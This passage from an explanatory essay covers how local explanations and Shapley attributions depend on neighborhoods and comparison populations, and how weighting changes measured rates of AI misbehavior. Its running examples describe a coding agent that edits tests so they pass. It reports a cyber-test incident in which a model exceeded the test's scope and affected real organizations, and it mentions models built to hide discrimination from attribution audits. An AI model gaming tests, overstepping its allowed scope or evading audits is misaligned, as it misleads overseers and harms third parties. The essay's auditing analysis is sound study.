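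This is a misreading of LIME rather than a case of the reference class problem. A linear model has the same slope in every neighborhood. LIME's coefficient measures whether a value in this bin gives a higher output than a value in the other bins, and for a middle bin on a straight line it does not. Han and colleagues exclude this mismatch by requiring the surrogate and the model to take the same kind of input. The cubic example has no such mismatch, and the slopes still differ. An auditor who gets conflicting explanations from two neighborhoods should therefore first check whether the method produced the conflict, for instance by running it on a linear model with known coefficients.

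Tests that compare explanations also depend on the choice of neighborhood. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict countries' life expectancy from 20 features and explained its outputs on 100 cases. They then altered the features that each explanation ranked lowest. A better explanation should lead to a smaller change in the output. Each group of methods did best on the kind of alteration it was built from. Setting features to zero favored the methods that switch features off or scale the input, while adding Gaussian noise favored SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients.

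Stability tests have the same difficulty. Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets*, studied a network that predicts frost in Polish municipalities from eight weather variables. Frost occurred in about 1 percent of the records. They scored an explanation as robust if it ranked the features in nearly the same order for neighboring inputs. They generated neighbors both by adding random noise and by moving each record slightly toward a typical record from a similar group, which keeps combinations of variables such as temperature and humidity realistic. The two methods gave different robustness scores, most of all for frost. These results are preliminary, but the pattern makes sense because, with so few frost records, random noise easily produces weather unlike any of them.

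LIME's own sampling ignores such combinations. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that it draws each feature independently, even when two features are strongly correlated in the data. For the loan model, this would produce applicants with thirty years in the job and a trainee's income. The surrogate also has to fit the model's output for these applicants, although hardly anyone like them will ever apply.

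### What an explanation implies about other inputs

People who receive an explanation often get the coefficients without the neighborhood. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove that such an explanation may imply nothing about any input other than the one explained, $x_0$. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other inputs that was still possible given the model's output on $x_0$. What it rules out depends on what the recipient already knows about the model.

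If the recipient knows only that the model is a smooth function with a given slope at $x_0$, the slope doesn't constrain the model's outputs on any finite list of other inputs. A smooth function can bend sharply between $x_0$ and the nearest input on the list, so it can have the stated slope and still match any outputs that a smooth function could have on those inputs. Knowing that the model is almost linear doesn't help either, since a straight line with tiny wiggles can have any slope at a given point. If the recipient also knows a limit on how fast the slope can change, the slope does constrain the outputs nearby. Such a limit partly replaces a stated neighborhood, because it shows how far from $x_0$ the slope can still be used to predict outputs well.

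Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other kinds of explanation, including rules such as "applicants with debts above 20,000 and income below 30,000 get rejected". If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, a rule with no exceptions is informative, but one that holds for 99 percent of the applicants it covers is not, because any finite list of applicants could consist entirely of exceptions. Venn's proportions are uninformative by this standard too. But a 99 percent rule is still an excellent basis for predicting the outcome for the next applicant, provided that applicant comes from the population in which the 99 percent holds. The proofs also allow for the worst function in a class, and trained models may be much better behaved. An auditor who can run the model can measure how its outputs change around $x_0$ instead of assuming this.

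Some auditors can't run the model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) describes a company that uses a model to screen job applications and gives each applicant a decision and an explanation. The company has a motive to make the explanations look fair. An auditor collects the decisions and explanations from many applicants and tries to check them against each other.

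One way to audit a company's explanations of its decisions is to treat each explanation as a region around the applicant and a simple rule that is supposed to reproduce the company's decisions inside that region. To check the rule, the auditor needs other applicants who fall in the same region. If the region contains 1 in 10,000 applicants and the auditor has collected 5,000 cases, an average of 0.5 of those cases will fall in it.

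Let $\lambda$ be the share of the population in the smallest region that the explanations use. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations are bad, meaning that the rule is wrong for more than a share $\gamma$ of the applicants in its region. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of cases that suffices is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda \gamma^2 \epsilon_1^2},$$

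where $\epsilon_1$ is the tolerance on the threshold $\gamma$ and $\epsilon_2$ the tolerance on the estimated share. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also prove that no cleverer auditor can avoid the dependence on $\lambda$ in general. One might hope to combine weak evidence from many regions, each with only one or two applicants in it. But they construct models for which a handful of applicants per region carries no information at all about whether the explanations are good, so there is nothing to combine.

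With many features, $\lambda$ can be extremely small. In one of their examples, the data lie on three closely spaced concentric spheres, and the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. A linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most a fraction $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, that fraction is less than one in a billion.

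These limits apply to auditors who must take cases as they come. An auditor who can submit inputs can generate as many as needed inside a single region and estimate the rule's error rate there, however small $\lambda$ is. To do this, the auditor needs to know the region and how to weight the inputs in it, and a list of coefficients provides neither. If the region contains almost no real applicants, even a successful check may not show that the explanation holds for anyone except the person who received it.

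### Altering a text

An auditor can raise someone's income by 1 percent, but no small change to the sentence "All tests should pass" is equally obvious. To find out whether that sentence led the coding agent to edit the test, the auditor has to delete it, blank it out, reword it or replace it.

For text, LIME deletes random words. Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023) list several drawbacks in *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*. Words depend on each other, so random deletion leaves fragments such as "Fix function tests should", and a model's response to fragments may not represent its response to normal text. Short texts also allow few deletions. The developer's request, "Fix the function. All tests should pass," has seven words, so there are only 128 ways to keep or drop them.

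Blanking a word out keeps its position in the text. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, a paper from August 2026, replaces a word, such as "green" in "He is a green hand", with a special mask token, and argues that this removes the word's meaning without making the input unnatural. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) disagree in *ICE*. They report that models that write text one word at a time produce degenerate outputs when given masks, and they use masks only for a different type of model. Which view is right for a given model probably depends on whether the model was trained on text containing such a token. A third approach has another model predict a plausible replacement. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, a paper from December 2025, includes both a method that overwrites whole sentences with end-of-text markers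 and one that fills the gap with another model's predictions.

Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the choice between deletion and replacement matters for seven language models with at most 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20 percent of words that an explanation ranked as most important, and either deleted the other words or replaced them with words from unrelated examples. They then did the same with random sets of words of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserved less of the original prediction than the explanation's words did.

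Their example is the phrase "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", with "gorgeous" and "seductive" selected as the explanation. Deleting the other words leaves "gorgeous seductive" as the model's input, and the win rate is 92 percent. Replacing them instead gives "gorgeous a seductive an", and the win rate is 68 percent.

The largest gap in the experiments was for Llama-3.2 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Explanations based on attention weights won 86.4 percent of comparisons under deletion but only 42.6 percent under replacement, which is worse than picking words at random. Explanations based on gradients won about 84 and 83 percent, so attention looked slightly better than gradients under deletion and far worse under replacement.

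That was an extreme case. Basu and Chakraborty tested attention on 28 combinations of model and task, and they count a result above 55 percent as positive evidence. Switching versions moved 5 of the 28 across that threshold. On short texts, deletion scored higher by a median of only 1.7 points. For another model, Qwen, the two win rates on the same sentence task were 77.3 and 77.5 percent. On long film reviews, replacement usually scored higher than deletion, perhaps because deleting four-fifths of a long review leaves little that resembles a review. Reasonable neighborhoods for text therefore often agree, and an auditor can check a particular case by running both.

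Letting a language model reword the input freely, as an earlier method did, produces more natural text, but *LIME-LLM* (2026) objects that it changes too much at once. If a paraphrase changes the grammar, tone and vocabulary together, a linear surrogate can't separate their effects. *LIME-LLM* instead keeps the chosen words exactly as they are and has a language model write new text only in the remaining slots. However, *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) duplicated, paraphrased and reordered whole prompts and found that the ranking of their parts by attribution stayed much the same on average, with modest variation under paraphrasing. It adds that a paraphrase can change how the parts of a prompt depend on one another, and that a good ranking should then change too.

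Using a language model to write the neighbors continues an older line of work. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), describes two early examples: MiCE, which looks for edits that reverse a classifier's decision, and Polyjuice, which generates varied, realistic rewrites for general use. Cai and colleagues built a method that generates neighbors with a neural network and found that its explanations depended strongly on which network they used. Because this worried them, they developed a second method that edits texts step by step according to how often short word sequences occur, so people can see where each neighbor came from.

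Neighbors can also come from real data. Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-interpretable Explanation in Code Clone Detection using LLM-based Post Hoc Explainer*, wanted to explain why a model judged two pieces of code to do the same job. They selected four or eight existing pairs of programs, about half of them from the same programming problem as the pair in question, gave them to ChatGPT-4 with the model's verdicts, and had it write the explanation. Every neighbor was code that someone had written, but two real programs differ in dozens of ways, so a different verdict on the second doesn't reveal which difference was responsible. An auditor of the coding agent would face the same problem when using other date-calculation tasks from its logs as neighbors.

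A generator might replace the sentence "All tests should pass" with "The tests are in the same folder," which removes the demand, or with "Make sure the tests succeed," which repeats it. Suppose the agent edits the test in 60 percent of runs when the request contains the demand, however worded, and in 10 percent when it doesn't. If half of the replacements repeat the demand, the average rate across all replacements is 35 percent, and the original sentence appears to raise the rate by 25 points. If the auditor discards the replacements that repeat the demand, the difference is 50 points. The 25-point difference is the effect of this sentence compared with what the generator tends to write in its place, while the 50-point difference is the effect of demanding that the tests pass.

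## Comparison populations in feature attribution

The effect of "All tests should pass" is 25 points or 50 points depending on which replacements the sentence is compared with. Attributions for tabular models involve a similar choice, which is easier to miss. Someone who reports that debts lowered an applicant's credit score by 12 points has compared the applicant's debts with those in another set of inputs, called the comparison population. This population can be a neighborhood like the ones LIME uses, every applicant in the training data, or one invented applicant.

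Many attributions of this kind are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. For a model, the features take the place of the players. The calculation starts with a random member *R* of the comparison population *D* and replaces its features one at a time, in random order, with those of the input *x*. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is replaced, over all orders and all members of the population.

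As a formula, let *v*(*S*) be the average output when the features in the set *S* come from *x* and the rest come from *R*:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\big[f(x_S, R_{\bar S})\big].$$

With *d* features in all, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. In every order the replacements turn *R* into *x*, so the changes add up to $f(x) - f(R)$. Averaging over the population gives

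$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}[f(R)].$$

The comparison population therefore affects both the total that the features have to account for and how they share it.

For a given *v*, Shapley values are the only way of dividing the total that satisfies a short list of axioms, and people often cite this as a reason to use them. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that researchers have defined *v* in many ways, so a single output has many Shapley values.

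### The goalkeeper's reflexes

Suppose a model values footballers by adding up their skills, each multiplied by a weight. For a linear model with independent features, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, derive a simple result:

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight and $\bar{x}_i$ is the feature's average in the comparison population. Take a goalkeeper whose reflexes are 82, and let the weight on reflexes be 1. With invented averages of 17 for all players, 70 for goalkeepers and 88 for elite goalkeepers, the attribution to his reflexes is +65, +12 or −6. The model's valuation of him is the same in all three cases, and better reflexes would always raise it.

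The largest figure, +65, is a poor measure of him as a goalkeeper. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove that the attribution for a population is the average of the attributions against each of its members. If one player in ten is a goalkeeper, the other players must average about 11 for reflexes. The +65 is then 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 70.9, so about 63.8 of it comes from comparing him with players in other positions.

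In *Do Not Explain Without Context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in a model that predicts players' market value from FIFA data. They explained its valuation of Yuriy Lodygin, a goalkeeper whose reflexes are rated 82. When they compared him with all players, reflexes contributed more to his valuation than any other feature. When they compared him with goalkeepers, the contribution was still positive but smaller, and when they compared him with the most valuable goalkeepers, it was negative because their reflexes are better than his. To advise Lodygin on how to raise his value, Woźnica and colleagues recommend comparing him with goalkeepers, or only with the best ones.

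Woźnica and colleagues examine a credit-scoring model's prediction for a borrower who went on to default, although the prediction was close to the median. When they compared this borrower with all borrowers, or with those who repaid, monthly income had the largest attribution. When they compared the borrower with other defaulters, income mattered less, while the number of payments more than 90 days late and the use of revolving credit mattered more. The use of revolving credit raised the prediction relative to the first two groups but lowered it relative to defaulters. Woźnica and colleagues think the bank should compare the borrower with other defaulters, since it wants to know why the model didn't predict a higher risk for someone who defaulted.

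*RelShap*, a method paper from August 2026, reports that the choice of reference data has a negligible effect on explanations, but it compares only the training data and the full dataset, which have nearly the same distribution. It also states that a large shift away from the training distribution can distort explanations. Using defaulters or elite goalkeepers as the comparison population is a deliberate shift of this kind.

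Even within one population, a small sample can produce a misleading attribution. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that repeated runs with different background samples can give different explanations of the same output. Merrick and Taly measured this effect for a model that predicts hourly bike rentals. With 100 random comparison inputs, the attribution to the hour of the day was −10 rentals, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the whole test set, the interval narrowed to between 0 and 5.1. A larger sample fixes this problem, but it doesn't determine which population to use, such as whether to compare Lodygin with all footballers or only with goalkeepers.

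### Marginal and conditional sampling

Even with a fixed comparison population, the missing features can be filled in different ways. Marginal sampling draws them from the whole population, regardless of the features taken from *x*, so, like LIME, it can give an applicant with thirty years in the job a trainee's income. Conditional sampling draws them only from members that share those features with *x*, here people who have also worked for thirty years.

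Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model that has two inputs but uses only the first, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. The average output is 1/2. For the input (1, 1) the output is 1, so the two features' attributions must sum to 1/2.

| Features taken from the input | Average output, marginal | Average output, conditional |
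|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under marginal sampling, setting $x_2$ to 1 never changes the average output, so $x_2$ gets an attribution of 0 and $x_1$ gets the full 1/2. Under conditional sampling, setting $x_2$ to 1 restricts the population to cases where $x_1$ is also 1. This raises the average output by 1/2 if $x_2$ is set before $x_1$ and doesn't change it if $x_2$ is set after. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is therefore 1/4, half of the total, although the model ignores $x_2$.

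Janzing and colleagues defend marginal sampling on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. Changing a real characteristic may change others, but anyone can change one input number and leave the rest alone. They conclude that an explanation of the program should measure the effect of changing the input alone, which marginal sampling does. The software package SHAP defined its values by conditional sampling but approximated them by marginal sampling. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation correct and the definition wrong, and they warn against changing the software to match its definition.

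Sundararajan and Najmi tested the conditional version on a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten features. The model ignores seven of the features, but this version gave all seven nonzero attributions. In a fairness analysis, such attributions could lead someone to conclude that a model uses a characteristic it ignores.

Their other objection is closely related to Reichenbach's narrowest class. Conditional sampling narrows the class containing the input as it fixes more features. When features are continuous, *x* may share no exact value with any other patient in the data. Fixing any single feature then leaves only *x* in the class, so whichever feature comes first gets the whole difference between the model's output for *x* and its average output. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets an equal share, whatever the model does. Counting nearby values as matches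 avoids this, but someone has to decide how near they must be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found that this choice changed the attributions.

The case for conditional sampling is based on the relationships between features in the data. Kumar and colleagues mention redlining, in which a lender's decisions depend on the neighborhood and so, indirectly, on race. If a model receives both features but uses only the neighborhood, race gets a marginal attribution of zero. Conditional sampling can give race some credit because race helps predict the neighborhood, and some researchers want an audit to detect this indirect dependence. *InstaSHAP* (2025) favors conditional methods more generally, arguing that marginal methods put too much weight on the model's algebra and too little on the statistical structure of the data.

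Marginal sampling also runs the model on combinations of feature values that don't occur in real data. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a model's third feature is always the product of the other two. Replacing the third feature alone breaks this relation and creates inputs that were absent from the training data, so the model's outputs on them may not reflect how it handles real cases. Other researchers have exploited this by building models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones, so that the models' marginal attributions look fair.

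Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. Conditional sampling avoids impossible inputs, but it requires a model of how all the features depend on each other, and adding a redundant column changes its results. In the two-input example, deleting the unused copy doubles the attribution to $x_1$ from 1/4 to 1/2 without changing any output. If $x_1$ were a sensitive characteristic, fairness audits run before and after the deletion would produce different numbers for what is effectively the same model.

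The case for marginal sampling is stronger when the question is only what a program does with its inputs, because conditional sampling can give credit to a feature that the program never reads. Marginal sampling still produces artificial inputs, which is a problem, but choosing comparison inputs that resemble *x* can make them less common.

### Comparing an input with its neighbors

Neighbourhood SHAP does this by giving more weight to members of the comparison population that are close to *x*. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, introduce it with a model that has two features:

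$$f(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} 2x_2^2 & \text{if } x_1 > 0, \\ -x_2^2 & \text{if } x_1 \le 0. \end{cases}$$

With $x_2$ fixed at 2, the output is 8 when $x_1 > 0$ and −4 when $x_1 < 0$. In the comparison population, each feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

If the features are independent, the ordinary Shapley value of $x_1$ is 3.75 everywhere to the right of the boundary and −3.75 everywhere to the left. It is therefore the same at $x_1 = 0.01$, where a tiny change would switch the output from 8 to −4, and at $x_1 = 3$, where only a large change would. With a narrow neighborhood, the attribution of $x_1$ is almost zero at $x_1 = 3$, because nearly all the neighbors are on the same side of the boundary. Just to the right of the boundary, it is about 6, because about half of the neighbors are on the other side.

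The weight on a comparison input falls with its distance from *x* according to an exponential function like LIME's, with a bandwidth $\sigma$. The weights become equal as $\sigma$ grows, and the result approaches ordinary SHAP. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, the comparison population concentrates at *x*, so the difference between *f*(*x*) and the average output disappears and every attribution goes to zero. An attribution near zero at a very small bandwidth is therefore no evidence that the model ignores the feature.

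Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting each feature's attribution over a range of bandwidths. This requires no more model runs, because the comparison inputs stay the same and only their weights change. The sum of the attributions changes with the bandwidth, so they rescale the attributions before comparing them.

In one plot, a model predicts daily bike rentals on a hot day, whose temperature is 0.82 on a scale where the median day is 0.50. Temperature has a positive attribution when the comparison covers all days and a negative one when it covers only similar days. This matches the data, in which rentals rise with temperature overall (a correlation of +0.47) but fall very slightly among days within 0.05 of this one (−0.08). In a Boston housing example, the attribution to the share of lower-status residents (18.76 percent) changes in the opposite direction, from negative when the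 comparison covers all districts to positive when it covers only similar ones.

The plot shows an auditor whether the choice of bandwidth matters for the case at hand. The auditor still has to choose a bandwidth and a distance measure, and at small bandwidths the estimates become noisy wherever data are sparse. The plot also covers only comparison populations that form a sequence from near to far, which excludes "accepted applicants" and "elite goalkeepers." Still, staying close to *x* does help with artificial inputs. When Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested a model built to hide its use of race from SHAP, the neighborhood version gave race a larger share of the attribution than ordinary SHAP did.

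### Why this output rather than that one?

A common reply is that these attributions don't conflict, because each answers a different question. Merrick and Taly base this reply on psychological research suggesting that people explain a surprising event by contrasting it with a more normal one. If software gives an essay a B+, the student probably wants to know why it didn't get an A−, so the comparison population should be essays that got an A−. Merrick and Taly want users to state the contrastive question first and then choose the population that fits it.

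They applied this to a model that estimates the risk of default. The model had rejected a high-income borrower whose estimated risk was 0.28. The borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00 in a comparison with all applicants, whose average risk was 0.14. These attributions rose to between 0.02 and 0.03 in a comparison with accepted applicants, whose average was 0.05. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both comparisons, at 0.10 for all applicants and 0.11 for accepted applicants. Someone who saw only the comparison with all applicants would have concluded that the other three features did not contribute to the rejection.

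More recent work has largely adopted this view. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that attributions should depend on the baseline, and that this is a failure only when someone leaves the baseline unstated or presents the result as the only correct attribution. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains models of physical systems, recommends choosing baselines case by case. For a quantity that can't be zero, such as density, it uses an average as the baseline. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) compares each input with a single other case, which may be random, similar by some general measure, or comparable by the standards of the field. In the field of house sales, a comparable case is a home that sold at a similar time and has a similar location, size and condition.

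The reply is entirely convincing for the goalkeeper. His reflexes are 65 points above the average player's and 6 below the average elite goalkeeper's, and these two facts do not conflict. Anyone who knows the weight and the three averages can calculate each attribution from any of the others.

Knowing what an explanation is for can also show that a particular comparison is useless. *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2021) describes Ruth, a loan applicant with a predicted chance of success of 0.73 when the bank requires 0.74. The average for all applicants is about 0.70. Comparing Ruth with that average explains why she scored slightly above it, but she wants to know why she was turned down. Watson instead compares her with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics. In this comparison, the size of her loan slightly raised her chances, but its duration, about twice the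 group's average, lowered them considerably, so she might ask for a shorter loan.

Ruth would still have to check that a shorter loan helps. Kumar and colleagues show why with the one-feature model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where *x* has mean 0 and variance 1. At $x = 1$ the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the attribution is +2. The output is already at its maximum there, so a larger *x* would lower it, though the positive attribution may suggest the opposite. They also object that "Why *f*(*x*) rather than the average output?" can be a strange question, since no case may actually have the average output.

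Opposite effects can cancel within the comparison population even when the question is stated. In the bike-rental model, the hour had an average attribution of only 3 rentals for a prediction of 210, but it had the largest attribution of any feature against more than 60 percent of the individual comparison inputs. The average was small because the hour raised the prediction relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others. Merrick and Taly advise looking at the spread of attributions before relying on their mean, and suggest grouping comparison inputs that give similar results.

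### When there has to be one verdict

The reply is weaker when people who would choose different comparisons need a single answer, such as whether a company's model relies on sex. Merrick and Taly describe a moving company whose model recommends every man and no woman. Nine in ten applicants are men. The model's output is 1 for a man and 0.9 on average, so under marginal sampling his sex has an attribution of 0.1. This attribution equals the share of women in the comparison population, so it would be 0.5 if half were women, 1 if all were, and 0 if none were.

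Each figure is a correct answer to some contrastive question. Being a man does little to distinguish him from the company's typical applicant, who is also a man. But the model discriminates completely in every case. If a regulator flagged attributions above 0.2, the company would pass because so few women had applied. Conditional sampling makes the company look even better. In this example, every woman who applied is a poor lifter, so being a good lifter reveals that an applicant is a man. Sex and lifting ability then get 0.05 each, although the model ignores lifting ability.

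A supposedly neutral baseline doesn't avoid the problem. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that setting every feature to zero can give odd results because the meaning of zero is arbitrary. If the moving company's data records women as 0 and men as 1, the zero baseline is a woman and a man's sex gets an attribution of 1, but reversing the coding changes that attribution to 0.

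Populations that are good for giving advice can be especially bad for detecting discrimination. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches a rejected applicant on everything the applicant can't change, so that the explanation mentions only things the applicant can change. Matching on sex gives sex an attribution of zero, however heavily the model relies on it. A company could truthfully give every rejected applicant such an explanation, and a regulator who collected thousands of them would find no sign of discrimination.

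Merrick and Taly prove that under marginal sampling, a feature that never affects the output gets zero attribution for every comparison population. So if a feature's attribution is zero for some populations and nonzero for others, one exact nonzero value is enough to show that the model uses the feature. Zeros alone may leave the question open, however many populations are tried, because the populations may not have varied the feature or its effects may have canceled out. An auditor who can run the model can test this more directly, without Shapley values, by changing only one feature, such as an applicant's sex, and checking whether the output changes.

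A model can use a feature in some decisions without relying on it in a particular one. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can be nonzero for features that are irrelevant to a prediction and zero for relevant ones. For example, suppose a lender accepts anyone with a high income or a guarantor, and the comparison population contains all four combinations equally often. For an accepted applicant with a high income and no guarantor, the Shapley values are +3/8 for income and −1/8 for the missing guarantor. But the high income was enough for acceptance, so the guarantor made no difference for this applicant. Someone asking whether the model relied on the guarantor therefore has to say whether they mean the lender's rule or this decision.

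Different comparison populations can lead to the same conclusion about how much a feature matters if their results all fall on the same side of the decision threshold. Watson considers a young Black defendant deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The program's code is not public, so Watson's experiment uses a model trained to imitate its scores. Suing is worth 5 to the defendant if the program is biased and −1 if it is not, and not suing is worth 0, so suing is the better choice when the probability of bias is above 1/6. The attribution to race differed more between Black and white defendants when the comparison population was young, lower-risk defendants with prior offenses than when it was the whole dataset. Both comparisons favored suing, so the defendant didn't have to choose between them. The choice could decide the case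 if a court required stronger evidence than one of them supplied.

Watson considers the objection that users could search for a population that gives the answer they want. He replies that there may be no cases that fit their criteria, that estimates from a handful of cases will be unstable, and that stating the criteria makes manipulation harder. These obstacles would stop someone from relying on five convenient cases, but they wouldn't stop the moving company from using its own applicants, a large, natural population that it can openly name.

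A law could settle part of this by defining the comparison, for instance by making the test whether a woman with the same qualifications would have got the job. It would also have to specify whether using neighborhood as a stand-in for race counts as relying on race, since marginal and conditional attributions can differ in such cases even when everyone agrees on the population. Both choices depend on what the law is meant to prevent, which can't be determined from the model's outputs.

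## How weighting and grouping change a measured rate of misbehavior

An attribution explains one decision, but a company about to release the coding agent wants to know how often it will misbehave across all of its work. That rate is the average $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)]$, where *f*(*x*) is the probability of misbehavior on input *x*. Auditors rarely know *D* input by input, though they may know roughly what share of it consists of tasks with a failing test, or of requests in Spanish. If they sort the inputs into groups that don't overlap, the rate becomes

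$$r(D) = \sum_g w_g\, r_g,$$

where $w_g$ is the share of *D* in group *g* and $r_g$ is the rate within that group. The shares depend mostly on what people use the model for. An audit can measure every $r_g$ correctly and still report the wrong overall rate because its shares are wrong. Each $r_g$ is itself an average, so it carries over to a new population only if the mix inside the group is about the same there.

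### Possible, frequent or bounded

An auditor needs different evidence depending on whether the claim is that the agent can alter a test, that it does so at a certain rate, or that its chance of doing so stays below some limit on every task of a certain kind.

One well-documented case can show that a behavior is possible, however rare or odd the input. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organizations.

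Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a testing procedure would wrongly report a harmful output 1 time in 100, a reproduced finding makes the odds that the model can produce that output 100 times higher. A run without the output hardly changes those odds, because a model that can produce a rare output usually won't do so in any given run.

A claim about a rate also needs inputs drawn from the relevant population, or a known weight for each group. In hacking exercises with the internet on and the safeguards off, 9 of 43 runs failed, a rate of 21 percent with a 95 percent interval from about 11 to 35 percent. These runs give no estimate for a different population, such as customers who use the model with safeguards to write spreadsheets.

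Neither a single case nor an average can show that a limit holds for every input. An agent that rarely alters tests on average may still alter one every time on a few tasks. The best support for such a limit is usually a safeguard that works regardless of the input. For example, if the operating system stops the agent from writing to the test folder, and the agent can't change that permission, it can't alter those tests whatever the request says.

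An auditor can also test every input when there are few enough. Keeping or dropping each of the seven words in the request "Fix the function. All tests should pass" gives 128 versions. The auditor could establish with 95 percent confidence that the chance of an altered test is below 1 percent on every version by running each one 781 times, about 100,000 runs in total, and finding no altered tests. Adding a few optional sentences to the request would multiply the number of runs many times over.

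### When the mix decides which model is better

Suppose an auditor compares two models on ordinary tasks and on pressured ones, where tests keep failing or a deadline is close. In this invented example, model C misbehaves on 0.5 percent of ordinary tasks and 30 percent of pressured tasks, and model D on 2 percent and 10 percent. If *w* is the share of pressured tasks, their overall rates are

$$r_C = 0.005 + 0.295\,w, \qquad r_D = 0.02 + 0.08\,w.$$

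| Share of pressured tasks | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.98% | 2.40% |
| 7% | 2.57% | 2.56% |
| 20% | 6.40% | 3.60% |

The lines cross at *w* = 0.015/0.215, or just under 7 percent. Below that share C has the lower rate, and above it D does. A company with no precise figure for *w* can still choose D if it is sure that at least a tenth of its tasks are pressured, so the crossing point is more useful to it than a ranking.

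The crossing point is also uncertain. If C's 30 percent comes from only 50 pressured runs, the true rate could easily be 20 or 40 percent, which would put the crossing point at 13 percent or just under 5 percent, respectively. An audit that uses mostly ordinary tasks, because most tasks are ordinary, may therefore have too few pressured runs to settle the ranking.

When two models are scored with the same group weights, changing those weights can reverse their ranking only if each model does better than the other in some group. Capability scores often meet this condition. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which sorts benchmark questions by subject and skill, found that 29.5 percent of pairs of models changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. The typical model's best and worst ranks across subjects were five places apart. Rates of misbehavior may be more or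 less consistent across groups than test scores. An auditor who has the results by group can check this directly.

### Better in both groups, worse overall

A stranger reversal can occur when the two models face different mixes of tasks. Here are the invented results for models A and B:

| | Ordinary tasks | Pressured tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18 of 900 (2%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 58 of 1,000 (5.8%) |
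| Model B | 1 of 100 (1%) | 270 of 900 (30%) | 271 of 1,000 (27.1%) |

Model B misbehaves less often than model A on both ordinary and pressured tasks, yet its overall rate is almost five times A's. This happens because both models misbehave far more often under pressure, and nine-tenths of B's tasks were pressured, against one-tenth of A's. Such reversals are called Simpson's paradox, after a short paper that Edward Simpson published in 1951, although Karl Pearson had described them in 1899 and George Udny Yule in 1903, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox*.

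The reversal cannot happen if both models get the same weights. If a share *w* of the tasks is pressured, A's rate is 2 + 38*w* percent and B's is 1 + 29*w* percent, so B's is lower for every *w*. On A's mix of tasks, B's rate would have been 3.9 percent, compared with A's 5.8 percent. *Simpson's Paradox: A Logically Benign, Empirically Treacherous Hydra* likewise traces the reversal to skewed weights and notes that normalizing the data removes it.

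A fixed test suite gives every model the same tasks, but many audits don't use one. An adaptive auditor, whether a person or another model, chooses each scenario based on what happened in the last. If B first fails under pressure, the auditor may apply more pressure and end up with 900 such tasks, while a different first failure leads the auditor to test A on other kinds of tasks. Real traffic can also give models different mixes of tasks. If developers send routine jobs to A because it is cheap and use B when they are stuck, B's logs will look worse than A's even if B is the better-behaved model on every job.

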